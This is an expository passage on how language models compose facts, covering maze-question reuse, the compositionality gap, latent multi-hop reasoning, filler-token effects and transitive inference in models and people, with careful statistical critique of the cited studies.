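If a model tends to get all three questions about a maze right or all three wrong, its paired standard error will be smaller than the rough one. GPT-5-mini's could be as low as about 0.9 points if its errors overlap as much as the totals allow, and its −2.2 would then be hard to attribute to chance. Calculating the paired standard error requires the results for each maze.

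Averaging over sizes also hides a lot of movement. This table gives the same difference separately for each maze size, in percentage points.

| Model | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −5 | +4 | −9 | 0 | +23 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −7 | +9 | −13 | +10 | +9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −4 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +1 | −2 | −10 | −10 | +9 |

Without the 9×9 mazes, Gemini's average falls from +2.6 to −2.5, Claude's falls from +1.6 to slightly below zero, and DeepSeek's falls to −5.3. No model then does better on the composed question than on the component questions, so all the evidence for a benefit from composition comes from the largest mazes.

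Gemini's 23-point difference there is the only one that clearly stands out, but it is suggestive at best. If the answers are independent, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about 0.4% of the time. It is also the largest of 20 differences. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, one of the methods in *evalci*, multiplies the smallest probability in a set by the size of the set, which raises 0.4% to about 8%.

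### An easier guess on the composed question

Gemini's gap has a plausible explanation other than reuse. On a 9×9 grid without walls, B is 16 steps from C and 8 from M. Walls lengthen both routes, but C starts out twice as far away, so "False" is a good guess for the composed question without looking at the maze. The component questions can't be guessed this way, because A is 8 steps from both M and B on the open grid, and the answer depends on where the walls are.

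On the 9×9 mazes, Gemini scored 52% and 50% on the component questions and 74% on the composed one. Claude and DeepSeek also did better on the composed question at this size, by nine points each. Gemini's scores are as one would expect if it could no longer measure distances in mazes this large and relied on the general layout instead. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and the study's tables don't give the share of mazes in which "False" was correct. If that share was around three quarters on the 9×9 mazes, a model that always answered "False" would have matched Gemini's score on the composed question.

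Results from the path-finding task in the same study make this kind of guess seem more likely. Li and colleagues report that the models' most common failure on that task was to head straight for the goal, ignoring the walls. Judging by straight-line distance gives "True, True, False" for every maze of every size, because the corners and the centre keep the same relative positions. The layout of the questions therefore provides a surface cue, in the sense used for the park example.

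Reuse could still be part of the explanation. As DeepSeek may have done in the repeated-question test, Gemini may have guessed its verdicts on the component questions and then worked out correct routes that it could use for the composed question. If so, it should get many of the mazes where the right answer is "True" right, whereas a model that defaults to "False" will get nearly all of them wrong. Splitting Gemini's 50 answers by the correct verdict would be a quick check.

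GPT-5-mini's results have a different problem. On the 9×9 mazes, it got two out of 50 right (4%) on each of the three questions. Tossing a coin would produce a score that low on a single question about once in a trillion tries. To be wrong on 96% of true-or-false questions, a model would have to work out the correct answers and then give the opposite. It's much more likely that most verdicts were missing and the scoring counted them as errors.

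The text measures are consistent with this. GPT-5-mini's ROUGE-L scores were 0.94 on the 8×8 mazes and 0.99 on the 9×9 mazes, so its explanations of different questions had almost identical wording. The judge's scores for the same answers averaged exactly zero. Blank replies or a repeated stock phrase could produce both results. For example, the replies might have hit a length limit before the model gave its verdicts.

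If so, the accuracy on larger mazes measures how often GPT-5-mini finished its reply, and its average of 51.5% over all questions and sizes isn't the result of guessing. Li and colleagues describe all four models as well above chance, which doesn't fit that average. The description also understates GPT-5-mini's accuracy on 5×5 and 6×6 mazes, where it missed only 5 of 200 component questions and 6 of 100 composed ones.

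### What a real difference would mean

More mazes would shrink the standard error, but the difference would still be hard to interpret. A model that always composed correctly when its work on both component questions was right, and guessed otherwise, would score just under 81% on the composed question. This assumes Gemini's accuracy on the component questions and independent errors, so the model would have both right in 61% of mazes and guess correctly in half of the remaining 39%. A model that ignored its earlier work and measured everything again, as accurately as before, would score about 78%. Gemini scored 80.8%, and the gap between the two predictions is smaller than the standard error.

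Reuse can also make the difference negative, because mistakes in the earlier routes carry over. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek could therefore have reused earlier routes more than Gemini did and scored worse because of it. The models' explanations make that unlikely, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

Accuracy on the 5×5 mazes was also close to the ceiling, with GPT-5-mini answering all 100 component questions correctly and Gemini answering 99. Neither model could therefore show a meaningful positive difference, even if reuse helped it. On easy mazes, reuse would mainly save effort, which accuracy doesn't measure. The length of the reasoning or the time it takes would be a better measure.

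This matters more with newer models. *SpatialBench* lists only the original four models, but the later GPT-5.4 scores 99% on *SnorkelSpatial*, Snorkel AI's own benchmark of problems on a two-dimensional grid. Those problems differ from the maze questions, but a model that strong might well answer all three maze questions correctly on nearly every small maze. The difference would then be close to zero whether or not the model reused its earlier answers.

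Changing the composed question to "Is M closer to A than to D?" would help. Answering it requires only the distances A–M and D–M, which a model will already have if it measured them to answer the component questions. In Maze II they are 8 and 4, so the answer is "False". Loops don't matter, because the distances are the same as before. Neither A nor D has an obvious advantage on an open grid of odd size, whereas a 6×6 or 8×8 grid has no middle cell, so M would have to sit slightly nearer one of the corners. The two component verdicts still wouldn't entail the answer, but it would follow from the distances the model measured to reach them.

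Even then, the more useful baseline is accuracy on the same composed question, about the same maze, in a conversation where nobody has asked the component questions first. Accuracy on the component questions is the wrong baseline because they involve different distances and may be easier or harder.

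## Asking the parts and the whole separately

All three maze questions were in one prompt, so a correct third answer could have come from the earlier work or from an ability the model had anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can ask the two component questions and the composed question in three separate conversations. The model then has no earlier answer to copy or route to read off.

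Asking the parts and the whole separately measures a model's ability to compose, but not whether it reuses an answer it has already given. A model could fail the whole question when asked it alone but succeed when both component answers are already in its context.

Most studies of this kind use chained questions, where the answer to one component question is the subject of the next. For example, "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" splits into "Who wrote it?" (John Boyne) and "When was John Boyne born?" (1971). The second component question includes Boyne's name, so a model can answer it correctly even if it would have named the wrong author.

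### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the models consistently failed on whole questions whose parts they could answer. The gap is

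(both parts right, whole wrong) / (both parts right)

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 composed questions. The model gets the first part right for 80 of them, the second part for 75, and both parts for 60.

| | Composed answer right | Composed answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| At least one part wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 15%, but that figure could fall just because a model answered fewer of the parts correctly. The gap excludes the five questions that the model got right despite missing at least one part.

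In October 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test with newer models and 18 tasks, each of which applies one function to an input and a second function to the result. Some tasks require facts, such as naming the country a park is in and then that country's capital. Others require only simple operations, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new input. A small version of Meta's Llama 3, with 3 billion parameters, failed 20% to 100% of the composed questions whose parts it could answer, depending on the task.

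Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters brought no improvement. Models that reason before answering also had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that o4-mini is proprietary, so it's hard to know why its gap is smaller.

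### What accuracy to expect from a chain

A composed question is harder than either of its parts, even for a model that always combines facts correctly, because a mistake on either part normally makes the final answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the model gets both parts right with probability p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are its accuracies on the two component questions. This product is the natural baseline for accuracy on the composed questions. In the example, it is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so a model with no trouble combining facts would score about 60%.

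Li and colleagues compared their composed score with the average of the two component scores instead. In the example, the average is 77.5%, so the model's 50% would look like a loss of 27.5 points. But 17.5 of those points come from having to get two things right at once. The other ten are a net figure, since the model lost 15 questions by failing to combine and gained five in some other way:

composed accuracy = (1 − gap) × P(both parts right) + P(a part wrong, whole right)

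0.50 = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.05

The product wouldn't have suited the maze test either, because it assumes that the composed question needs both component answers, and the third maze question needed neither. True-or-false questions also need an allowance for lucky guesses.

The baseline drops quickly as chains get longer. At 88% accuracy per fact, it is 36% for eight facts, so a low score on eight-fact questions is weak evidence of a problem with composition.

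Mistakes often aren't independent, though. A model that can't name the author of an obscure novel probably knows little about that author's life. If a model gets the first part right on 80 of 100 questions and the second part right on 75, it could get both right on anywhere from 55 to 75. Researchers who have the model's answer to every question can count these cases directly, as they do when measuring the compositionality gap. They need to multiply the two accuracies only when they have just the totals.

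A model's accuracy on the parts can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the whole. Across Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the share of examples where the small Llama model got both parts right did not correlate with the share where it also got the composition right.

### Checking that the model knows the parts

A model may answer a component question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. If it then fails on the composed question, the compositionality gap counts this as a failure to compose, although the cause may be unreliable knowledge. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the model's knowledge twice.

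The benchmark has 390 questions built from 79 historical facts, such as the year of the telephone's invention. The depth of a question is roughly the number of facts it requires, from two to 11. To pass the first check, a model must give the right answer to all four wordings of every fact the question needs. This is much stricter than asking once. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a date right each time, independently, it has only a 24% chance of getting it right all four times. To pass the second check, the model must also answer each sub-question correctly on its own, in the form the composed question uses. Residual composition failure is the share of questions that pass both checks and still get a wrong composed answer.

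The extra check removed 15–44% of the questions that would have passed the usual single check and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

At depth two, three models with similar knowledge had very different results.

| Model | Accuracy on single facts | Questions that passed both checks | Composed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0 (0%) |
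| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

These samples are small. If Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 were equally good at composing, all three failures would still be Qwen2.5's about one time in five by chance. The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is much harder to explain by chance, because if those two were equally good, all nine failures would be DeepHermes's only about one time in a thousand.

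A larger test, also of short chains, gave the same order but a smaller difference. Out of 360 questions, Qwen3 got none wrong, Qwen2.5 got 39 wrong (10.8%) and DeepHermes got 59 wrong (16.4%). Yu and colleagues chose facts that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral all knew reliably. They didn't choose facts based on what DeepHermes knew, so missing knowledge may explain some of its failures.

All of these rates are probably too high. The model that judged the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was strict. In a sample that deliberately included many doubtful cases, it accepted only 57% of the answers that a human accepted. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 70 of them to formatting or scoring, so they describe residual composition failure as an upper limit.

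Failure rates rose with depth and also varied by type of task. At depth four, Qwen3 failed on five of the 13 questions about which events came after a given one, and on 13 of the 14 about putting events in order of date. Four events can be ordered in 24 ways, and one misplaced event makes the whole answer wrong.

#### More reasoning and more training

Yu and colleagues report that chain of thought reduces residual composition failure three- to fivefold, but their detailed results are more modest. Qwen3's rate roughly halved at depth four, from 56.8% to 28.6%, and fell by a factor of four at depth eight, from 92.3% to 23.1%. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 69.8% to 39.3% at depth four and from 81.1% to 55.6% at depth eight, but didn't improve at depth two. Some of the samples are tiny. At depth eight, for example, longer reasoning corrected three of Qwen3's four failures.

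The comparison is also between short and long reasoning, because the standard prompt already called for one to four sentences before the answer. On 122 questions that had passed the knowledge check, Qwen2.5 got 26.2% right with those sentences and 19.7% without them. It declined to answer 3.3% of the questions with them and 25.4% without. Some of the apparent inability to combine facts may therefore be a tendency to decline when prompted to answer immediately.

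Training can improve composition while barely changing what a model knows. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on questions of depths two and four, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy on single facts changed by less than two points, but residual composition failure at depth four fell from 69.8% to 24.5%.

The training set had 120 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has at those depths, so the model may have been trained on the test questions themselves. But memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Another copy of the model was trained directly on the correct answers to the same questions, and its failure rate fell only to 63.8%. The rate at depth six, which wasn't in the training set, also fell, from 78.9% to 59.5%, though the rate at depth eight barely changed.

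#### A contradiction in the spatial results

One part of the study resembles the mazes more closely. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 facts about the positions of invented objects and asked questions that required linking several of them. The facts were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember anything. It answered every sub-question correctly for 12 of the 33 questions about chains running east and six of the 33 about chains running north. The study reports that it then got the composed question wrong in 11 of those 12 cases (91.7%) and five of those six (83.3%).

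Those figures conflict with the rest of the same table, which gives the model's accuracy on all 33 eastward questions as 97.0%. That leaves one wrong answer, not 11. For the northward questions, 93.9% accuracy leaves two wrong answers, not five. The study also reports a total of 32 failures out of 36 across its spatial, family and number tasks, but the failures in the individual rows add up to 28. Perhaps the two columns were scored by different rules. Until someone explains the discrepancies, the spatial results aren't a reliable measure of how often composition fails.

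If the accuracy column is the correct one, the result is more surprising. The model answered 32 of the eastward questions correctly but answered all the sub-questions correctly for only 12 of them, so it got at least 20 questions right despite getting one or more of their sub-questions wrong.

### Right answers with a wrong part

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found the same pattern more clearly. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B two documents and a question that needed both. For example, one question asks what government post was held by the woman who played a certain film role. An English document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French document gives the post she later held. They removed any question that the models could answer from one document alone.

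They also asked the two component questions separately. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, 33% of the correct answers to the composed question came with a wrong answer to the first component question and a right answer to the second. The figure was 25% for questions in Arabic and 12% for questions in English. When the question and all the documents were in English, it was 7%.

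In these cases the model seems to have used the first document without being able to name the person it described. Meng and colleagues measured each document's contribution by removing its words and seeing how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Adding other documents on similar topics lowered the scores on these questions more than adding unrelated ones did.

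Scoring may explain some of the rest. The model answered in the wrong language more often when Arabic, Chinese or Russian questions came with documents in other languages. If it found the right actress but wrote her name in the wrong script, the component answer would count as wrong.

The study also reports "compositional failure" in up to 18% of cases, which is a different measure from the compositionality gap. Meng and colleagues divide the failures by all the wrong composed answers, whereas Press and colleagues divide them by all the questions with both parts right. In the 100-question example, the 15 failures would be 30% by the first method (15 out of 50) and 25% by the second (15 out of 60). The 18% is for Chinese questions with Chinese documents, and the figures for mixed languages were lower, between 5% and 11%.

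For the questions the model had failed in this way, Meng and colleagues then asked it the component questions one at a time and showed it both of its answers before asking the composed question again. The average overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 7% to 40%. The second component question had the same answer as the composed question, so the model only needed to copy that answer to answer the composed question.

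These cases are a problem for any test that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer how a model solved a chained question. A model that gets a component question wrong but the chained question right may still have used the component, in a form it couldn't put into words when asked for it directly.

### Answering without written steps

Asking the questions in separate conversations keeps a model from copying its earlier answers, but it can still produce the component answers again. If the model is allowed to write out its steps, it can name John Boyne, recall his date of birth and use what it has written to answer the question. Forbidding written steps tests whether it can connect the facts internally.

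Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026). A typical two-step question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Three-step questions add another lookup, such as the birth year of whoever won an award in a certain year. Models had to answer without writing anything first. The questions combined facts that rarely occur together, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

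Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini's figures are slightly uncertain because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but still saw a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

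Missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so it would be expected to know both steps of a two-step question over 99% of the time. With reasoning allowed, it answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly. Without reasoning, it did worse on the two-step questions than Opus 4, which answered 31% correctly.

How the facts are combined matters at least as much as how many there are. When asked to add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. A model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%, because that lookup can't start until the sum is ready. The kiosk–oak comparison is more like the addition, since a model can find both distances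 at the same time and then compare them.

#### Why meaningless text helps

Gemini got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right when Greenblatt put filler, which is text with no useful content, between the question and the answer. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. For Opus 4, filler raised the two-step score from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

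The filler adds no information, but the network computes hidden states at every extra position and can use them to work on the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two openly available models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense for a network that processes text from left to right. Scrambled sequences helped less than dots or ordinary counting.

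Adding two remembered facts was harder for these models. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21% to 24%, and Kimi's from 27% to 36%. When DeepSeek got a sum wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually find both numbers in its hidden states but not the total, so it had recalled the parts but failed to combine them.

The benefit of filler varies a great deal between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 13 of them on arithmetic. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most, and GLM-5 had no significant gain. GPT-5.5 already scored close to perfect without filler.

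In a test of reuse, a model may do better on a composed question after two component questions because the extra text gave it more positions to compute in, even if it never used the answers. A fair comparison would put unrelated text of the same length, or questions about a different map, before the composed question. It would also keep the amount of text between the question and the answer the same.

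#### Longer chains in later models

By September 2026, at least one model could follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked two OpenAI models each one at least 20 times, without written reasoning. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage about four or five steps and GPT-5.6 Sol about two or three.

One group of questions shows how each extra step affects the model's performance. The shortest requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace part of the question with a description the model has to work out first.

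| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same again, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last row is the most informative. A model this strong almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the product of the accuracies predicts a score close to 62%, but Astra scored 20%. Adding a step that is easy for the model on its own made it fail on most attempts, which suggests that the chain's length was the problem.

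Astra's design may partly explain its lead. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it uses a looped network, which passes its hidden states through some of the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects this gives the model several chances to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the lead simply to Astra's greater intelligence, and its researchers said they had limited the use of looping.

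Astra also leads on arithmetic. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a test in which each small calculation depends on earlier ones. Astra could handle about four times as much of this arithmetic as the next best OpenAI model before its success rate fell to 50%.

### Why two known facts may not combine

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause in training. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and details such as a birthday and a university. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models six times larger did no better.

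Karmim and colleagues then added texts that combined facts about some of the people but not others. They tried nine versions. Accuracy on two-step questions rose to as much as 76% for people whose facts were combined, but stayed at 1–2% for everyone else in every version. The added texts didn't teach the models to combine facts in general.

Even the 76% may not reflect composition. Texts that spelled out the whole chain, including the friend's name, had no effect on their own. The texts that helped left out the name and directly stated, for example, the birthday of a person's friend. That statement already answers a two-step question, so a model could have learned it as a single fact. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1%, which is consistent with this explanation. Karmim and colleagues also think the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method.

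Larger models can have the same difficulty with newly learned facts. Balesni and colleagues, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models recalled each fact perfectly but were no better than chance at combining two of them without written steps. They succeeded if both facts had been in the same training document, or if one of the two was a real fact learned in the original training.

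This helps explain why Gemini 3 Pro can combine an atomic number with a list of prizewinners while the small models can't combine a friendship with a birthday. Ordinary text mentions chemical elements and Nobel laureates in a wide variety of contexts, while each invented person appears in only a few. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether natural text of that kind can replace their combined examples.

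*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) describes a test of two-step reasoning that leaves out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine the two facts 80% of the time when the unstated middle answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. A score for two-step reasoning can therefore change a great deal with the choice of questions.

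All of these difficulties concern facts a model has to remember. Balesni and colleagues found that models could also combine two invented facts without written steps if both were in the prompt. Greenblatt similarly found that, with tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and both the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It only had to find an entry in one table and look it up in the next. A park map is also in the prompt, but it doesn't list the distances, so the model has to work them out before it can combine them.

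## Chaining comparisons along an order

If Ben is taller than Cleo and Cleo is taller than Dev, Ben must be taller than Dev. This makes transitive inference a cleaner test of composition than the maze questions, where the third answer didn't follow from the first two. However, a model can also get the third comparison right without combining the first two.

### Two ways to compare Ben and Dev

Suppose that five people, from tallest to shortest, are Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli. A prompt gives the comparisons between neighbours in scrambled order:

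- Cleo is taller than Dev.
- Ana is taller than Ben.
- Dev is taller than Eli.
- Ben is taller than Cleo.

It then asks whether Ben is taller than Dev.

One strategy is to give each person a number on a scale. For example, Cleo could be at 0, Ben at 1, Ana at 2, Dev at −1 and Eli at −2. Ben's number is higher than Dev's, so Ben is taller. Building the scale takes a pass through all the comparisons, but after that one subtraction is enough to compare any two people. Russin and colleagues call this the geometric strategy. It suits orders that a model learned in training, such as animals by weight, because the scale already exists.

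The other strategy, which they call algebraic, works through the given comparisons. To compare Ben with Dev, the model combines the comparison that links Ben to Cleo with the one that links Cleo to Dev. This works for people the model has no prior information about, but longer chains take more steps. Getting from Ana to Eli takes four comparisons and three inferences.

A walk can also succeed after starting in the wrong direction. Someone who starts from Ben may find Ana first. Nobody is taller than Ana, so everyone else in the line, including Dev, must be shorter than Ben. This argument is valid but uses neither of the comparisons that connect Ben to Dev.

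### Opposite effects of distance

The distance between two people is the number of given comparisons that separate them. It is two for Ben and Dev, and four for Ana and Eli.

On a learned scale, distant pairs are easier. A model's idea of each animal's weight is only approximate, so it may confuse a zebra with an elk but will hardly ever confuse a giraffe with a wolf. If the error in the difference between two places follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct answer at distance d is

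P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Psychologists call this pattern the symbolic distance effect.

Chaining makes distant pairs harder, because every extra step is another opportunity to fail. Russin and colleagues model this with a solver that can take at most K steps and guesses if it hasn't finished by then:

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(L ≤ K)

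L is the number of steps the walk needs. The table shows the two formulas' results for a nine-item order when no question involves the end items. It uses the values from Russin and colleagues' illustration, where σ is 3 and K is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scale | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
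| Chaining | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

Chaining is always correct at distance one because the answer is in the prompt. After distance two, accuracy falls slowly because about half of the walks go the wrong way and soon reach an end of the order.

When a model answers every question correctly, its accuracy no longer differs between near and distant pairs, but its confidence still may. Singh trained small networks only on neighbouring pairs and found that they were more confident about distant pairs even when all their answers were correct.

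### Networks, people and language models

Russin and colleagues looked for both effects in small networks, people and language models. They trained ten networks to write out steps when solving ordering problems given in the prompt, and then trained them on the neighbouring pairs of one fixed seven-item order. Accuracy rose with distance when the networks had to rely on the order they had learned, but fell with distance when the items were new and the prompt gave the comparisons. In the second case, distant pairs also needed more written steps.

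The 40 people in the study had to work out which pictures imaginary aliens preferred. They practised on neighbouring pairs from one order of seven pictures. Later they answered questions about those pictures with the clues hidden, and about new pictures with all the clues visible. Accuracy again rose with distance for the learned order and fell for new ones. Response times for new pictures rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, but stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for learned pictures.

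Only 22 of the 40 people individually showed both accuracy effects, though 39 took longer over distant pairs of new pictures. People also seem to have changed strategy during practice. In the first 50 practice questions, they were less accurate when more pictures lay between the two in the question. In the last 50, the number of pictures in between made little difference. This is consistent with a switch from chaining to using a learned scale.

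For the language models, the familiar items were countries, US states and cities ordered by population, countries ordered by area, and animals ordered by weight. The prompt gave no comparisons for these, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The new items were 11 common first names, such as Bob and Mary, with heights assigned at random. For these, the prompt gave all ten comparisons between neighbours in the height order. A second version used invented cities. The questions covered only the middle seven items of each order, because some models did better near the ends.

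The 22 models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Four did no better than chance on the familiar orders. In 15 of the other 18, when the models had to answer immediately, accuracy rose with distance for familiar items and fell with distance for new ones. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each case, only four or five models would show both effects. In 15 of all 22 models, accuracy on new items was lower for the farthest pairs than for the nearest.

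The drop in accuracy on new items is weaker evidence of chaining than it looks. A model that copied the stated comparisons and guessed the rest would also show a drop, from 100% at distance one to 50% at every other distance. The drop does suggest that most models hadn't built a reliable scale from the comparisons in the prompt before answering.

The length of the models' reasoning is better evidence. Russin and colleagues let the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens and recorded how many tokens each model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models where they could measure this, new items required more reasoning than familiar ones, and the amount grew with distance.

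They also counted the inferences that two Qwen models wrote down. A pair at distance d requires d − 1 inferences. On the first names, both models wrote at least 90% of the required inferences within 512 tokens at every distance. These models were clearly chaining comparisons when they wrote out their reasoning, whether or not they did so when they had to answer immediately.

Interventions on one of the two, Qwen3-32B, suggest that the strategies use different parts of the network. When Russin and colleagues erased the part of its hidden states that encoded rank, the model did worse on familiar orders but could still reason about new ones. When they disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relevant comparisons during reasoning, the model did worse on new orders but could still handle familiar ones.

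In the main experiment, the small networks learned to copy out the given comparisons one by one. Russin and colleagues trained ten others to write the conclusion reached so far at every step, such as "Ben over Cleo", "Ben over Dev", "Ben over Eli". These written steps look the most like reusing an earlier answer, but the networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs, although more were expected. Taking more steps for more distant pairs is therefore a sign that a network is going through the given comparisons one by one, and the absence of this pattern doesn't rule out composition.

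### When the given order contradicts the world

A prompt can also compare familiar things. Given that whales are heavier than dogs and dogs are heavier than mice, a model can answer that whales are heavier than mice from general knowledge, without using either statement. If the prompt reverses the order, the model has to use the statements to answer correctly, because general knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

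Russin and colleagues tested this by giving the models real-world orders, either unchanged or reversed, and telling them to use only the comparisons given. When the models had to answer immediately, they were more accurate on the unchanged orders in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. On the reversed orders, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations, and 1,024 tokens of reasoning added at least ten points in 89.

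People had the same difficulty. In a second experiment, 99 people read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and had to answer according to the statements. The 49 who saw true statements typically answered in 1.9 seconds, hardly enough time to read eight sentences, so most of them probably relied on what they already knew. The other 50 saw shuffled orders and typically took 10.3 seconds. At distances of two or more, this group was right 83–87% of the time when the correct answer matched the real world, and 56–61% when it didn't.

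Prior knowledge can also affect how a model links the middle of a chain. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was given a prompt that reversed the real population ranking of US states, and was asked whether New York was larger than Alabama. It correctly built one chain from New Jersey through New York to Texas and another from Kansas through Alabama to Indiana. The prompt joined these chains by placing Indiana above New Jersey, which makes the answer "false". The model instead joined them by placing Texas above Kansas, which is true of the real states but wasn't in the prompt. It wrote that the result was a loop but still answered "true".

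This answer combined two of the routes from the park example, taking most of the chain from the prompt and one link from memory. A test that classifies each answer as either composed or recalled would have no category for it. In another example, Qwen3-32B reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning but then gave the opposite answer. A score based only on final answers would count that as a failure to chain.

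### Learning to infer from the prompt

The small networks in the park discussion copied the labels of neighbouring pairs, which shows that a network can read an order from its prompt without learning to make inferences from it. Geerts and colleagues also tried three other kinds of training.

When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network could store it in its weights, and it correctly inferred pairs it had never seen. It was also more accurate on pairs further apart in the order. When the order changed with every prompt, the network inferred unseen pairs only if its training had included questions about non-neighbours, or if it had first been trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. After the straight-line training, it was also more accurate on pairs further apart.

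That last result complicates the link between new items and chaining, because a network can apparently build a scale from comparisons in its prompt. Better accuracy on distant pairs therefore doesn't prove that it learned the order in training. Geerts and colleagues found a related effect in seven language models that could answer only "yes" or "no". Telling the models to imagine the items on a number line worked better than telling them to imagine a circle, except in the smallest model. The difference was largest when the given order contradicted the real one.

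Written steps don't always help with longer chains either. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether logical statements were true, some by writing a proof first and others by answering immediately. They trained all the models on statements with short proofs, then tested them on statements with longer ones.

Writing proofs usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. But models that answered immediately did better on a narrow set of pigeonhole problems, which can require extremely long proofs. Their lead was as much as 50 points among models with 7 billion parameters. The proof-writing models often didn't finish their proofs, and even when they gave the right verdict, the proof wasn't always valid.

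Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one-layer networks that had to decide whether one symbol led to another along a chain. As the number of separate chains grew, networks that answered immediately got worse at distances they hadn't trained on, while those that first listed the symbols in a chain did not. But answering immediately scaled better to longer chains. Doubling a network's width let it handle chains about twice as long if it answered immediately, but only about 1.4 times as long if it listed the symbols first.

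However, this small task doesn't really test ordering, because the two symbols in every false example came from different chains. A network only had to recognise whether the symbols were in the same chain, not work out which came first. The results are more useful as evidence that long reasoning has drawbacks of its own.

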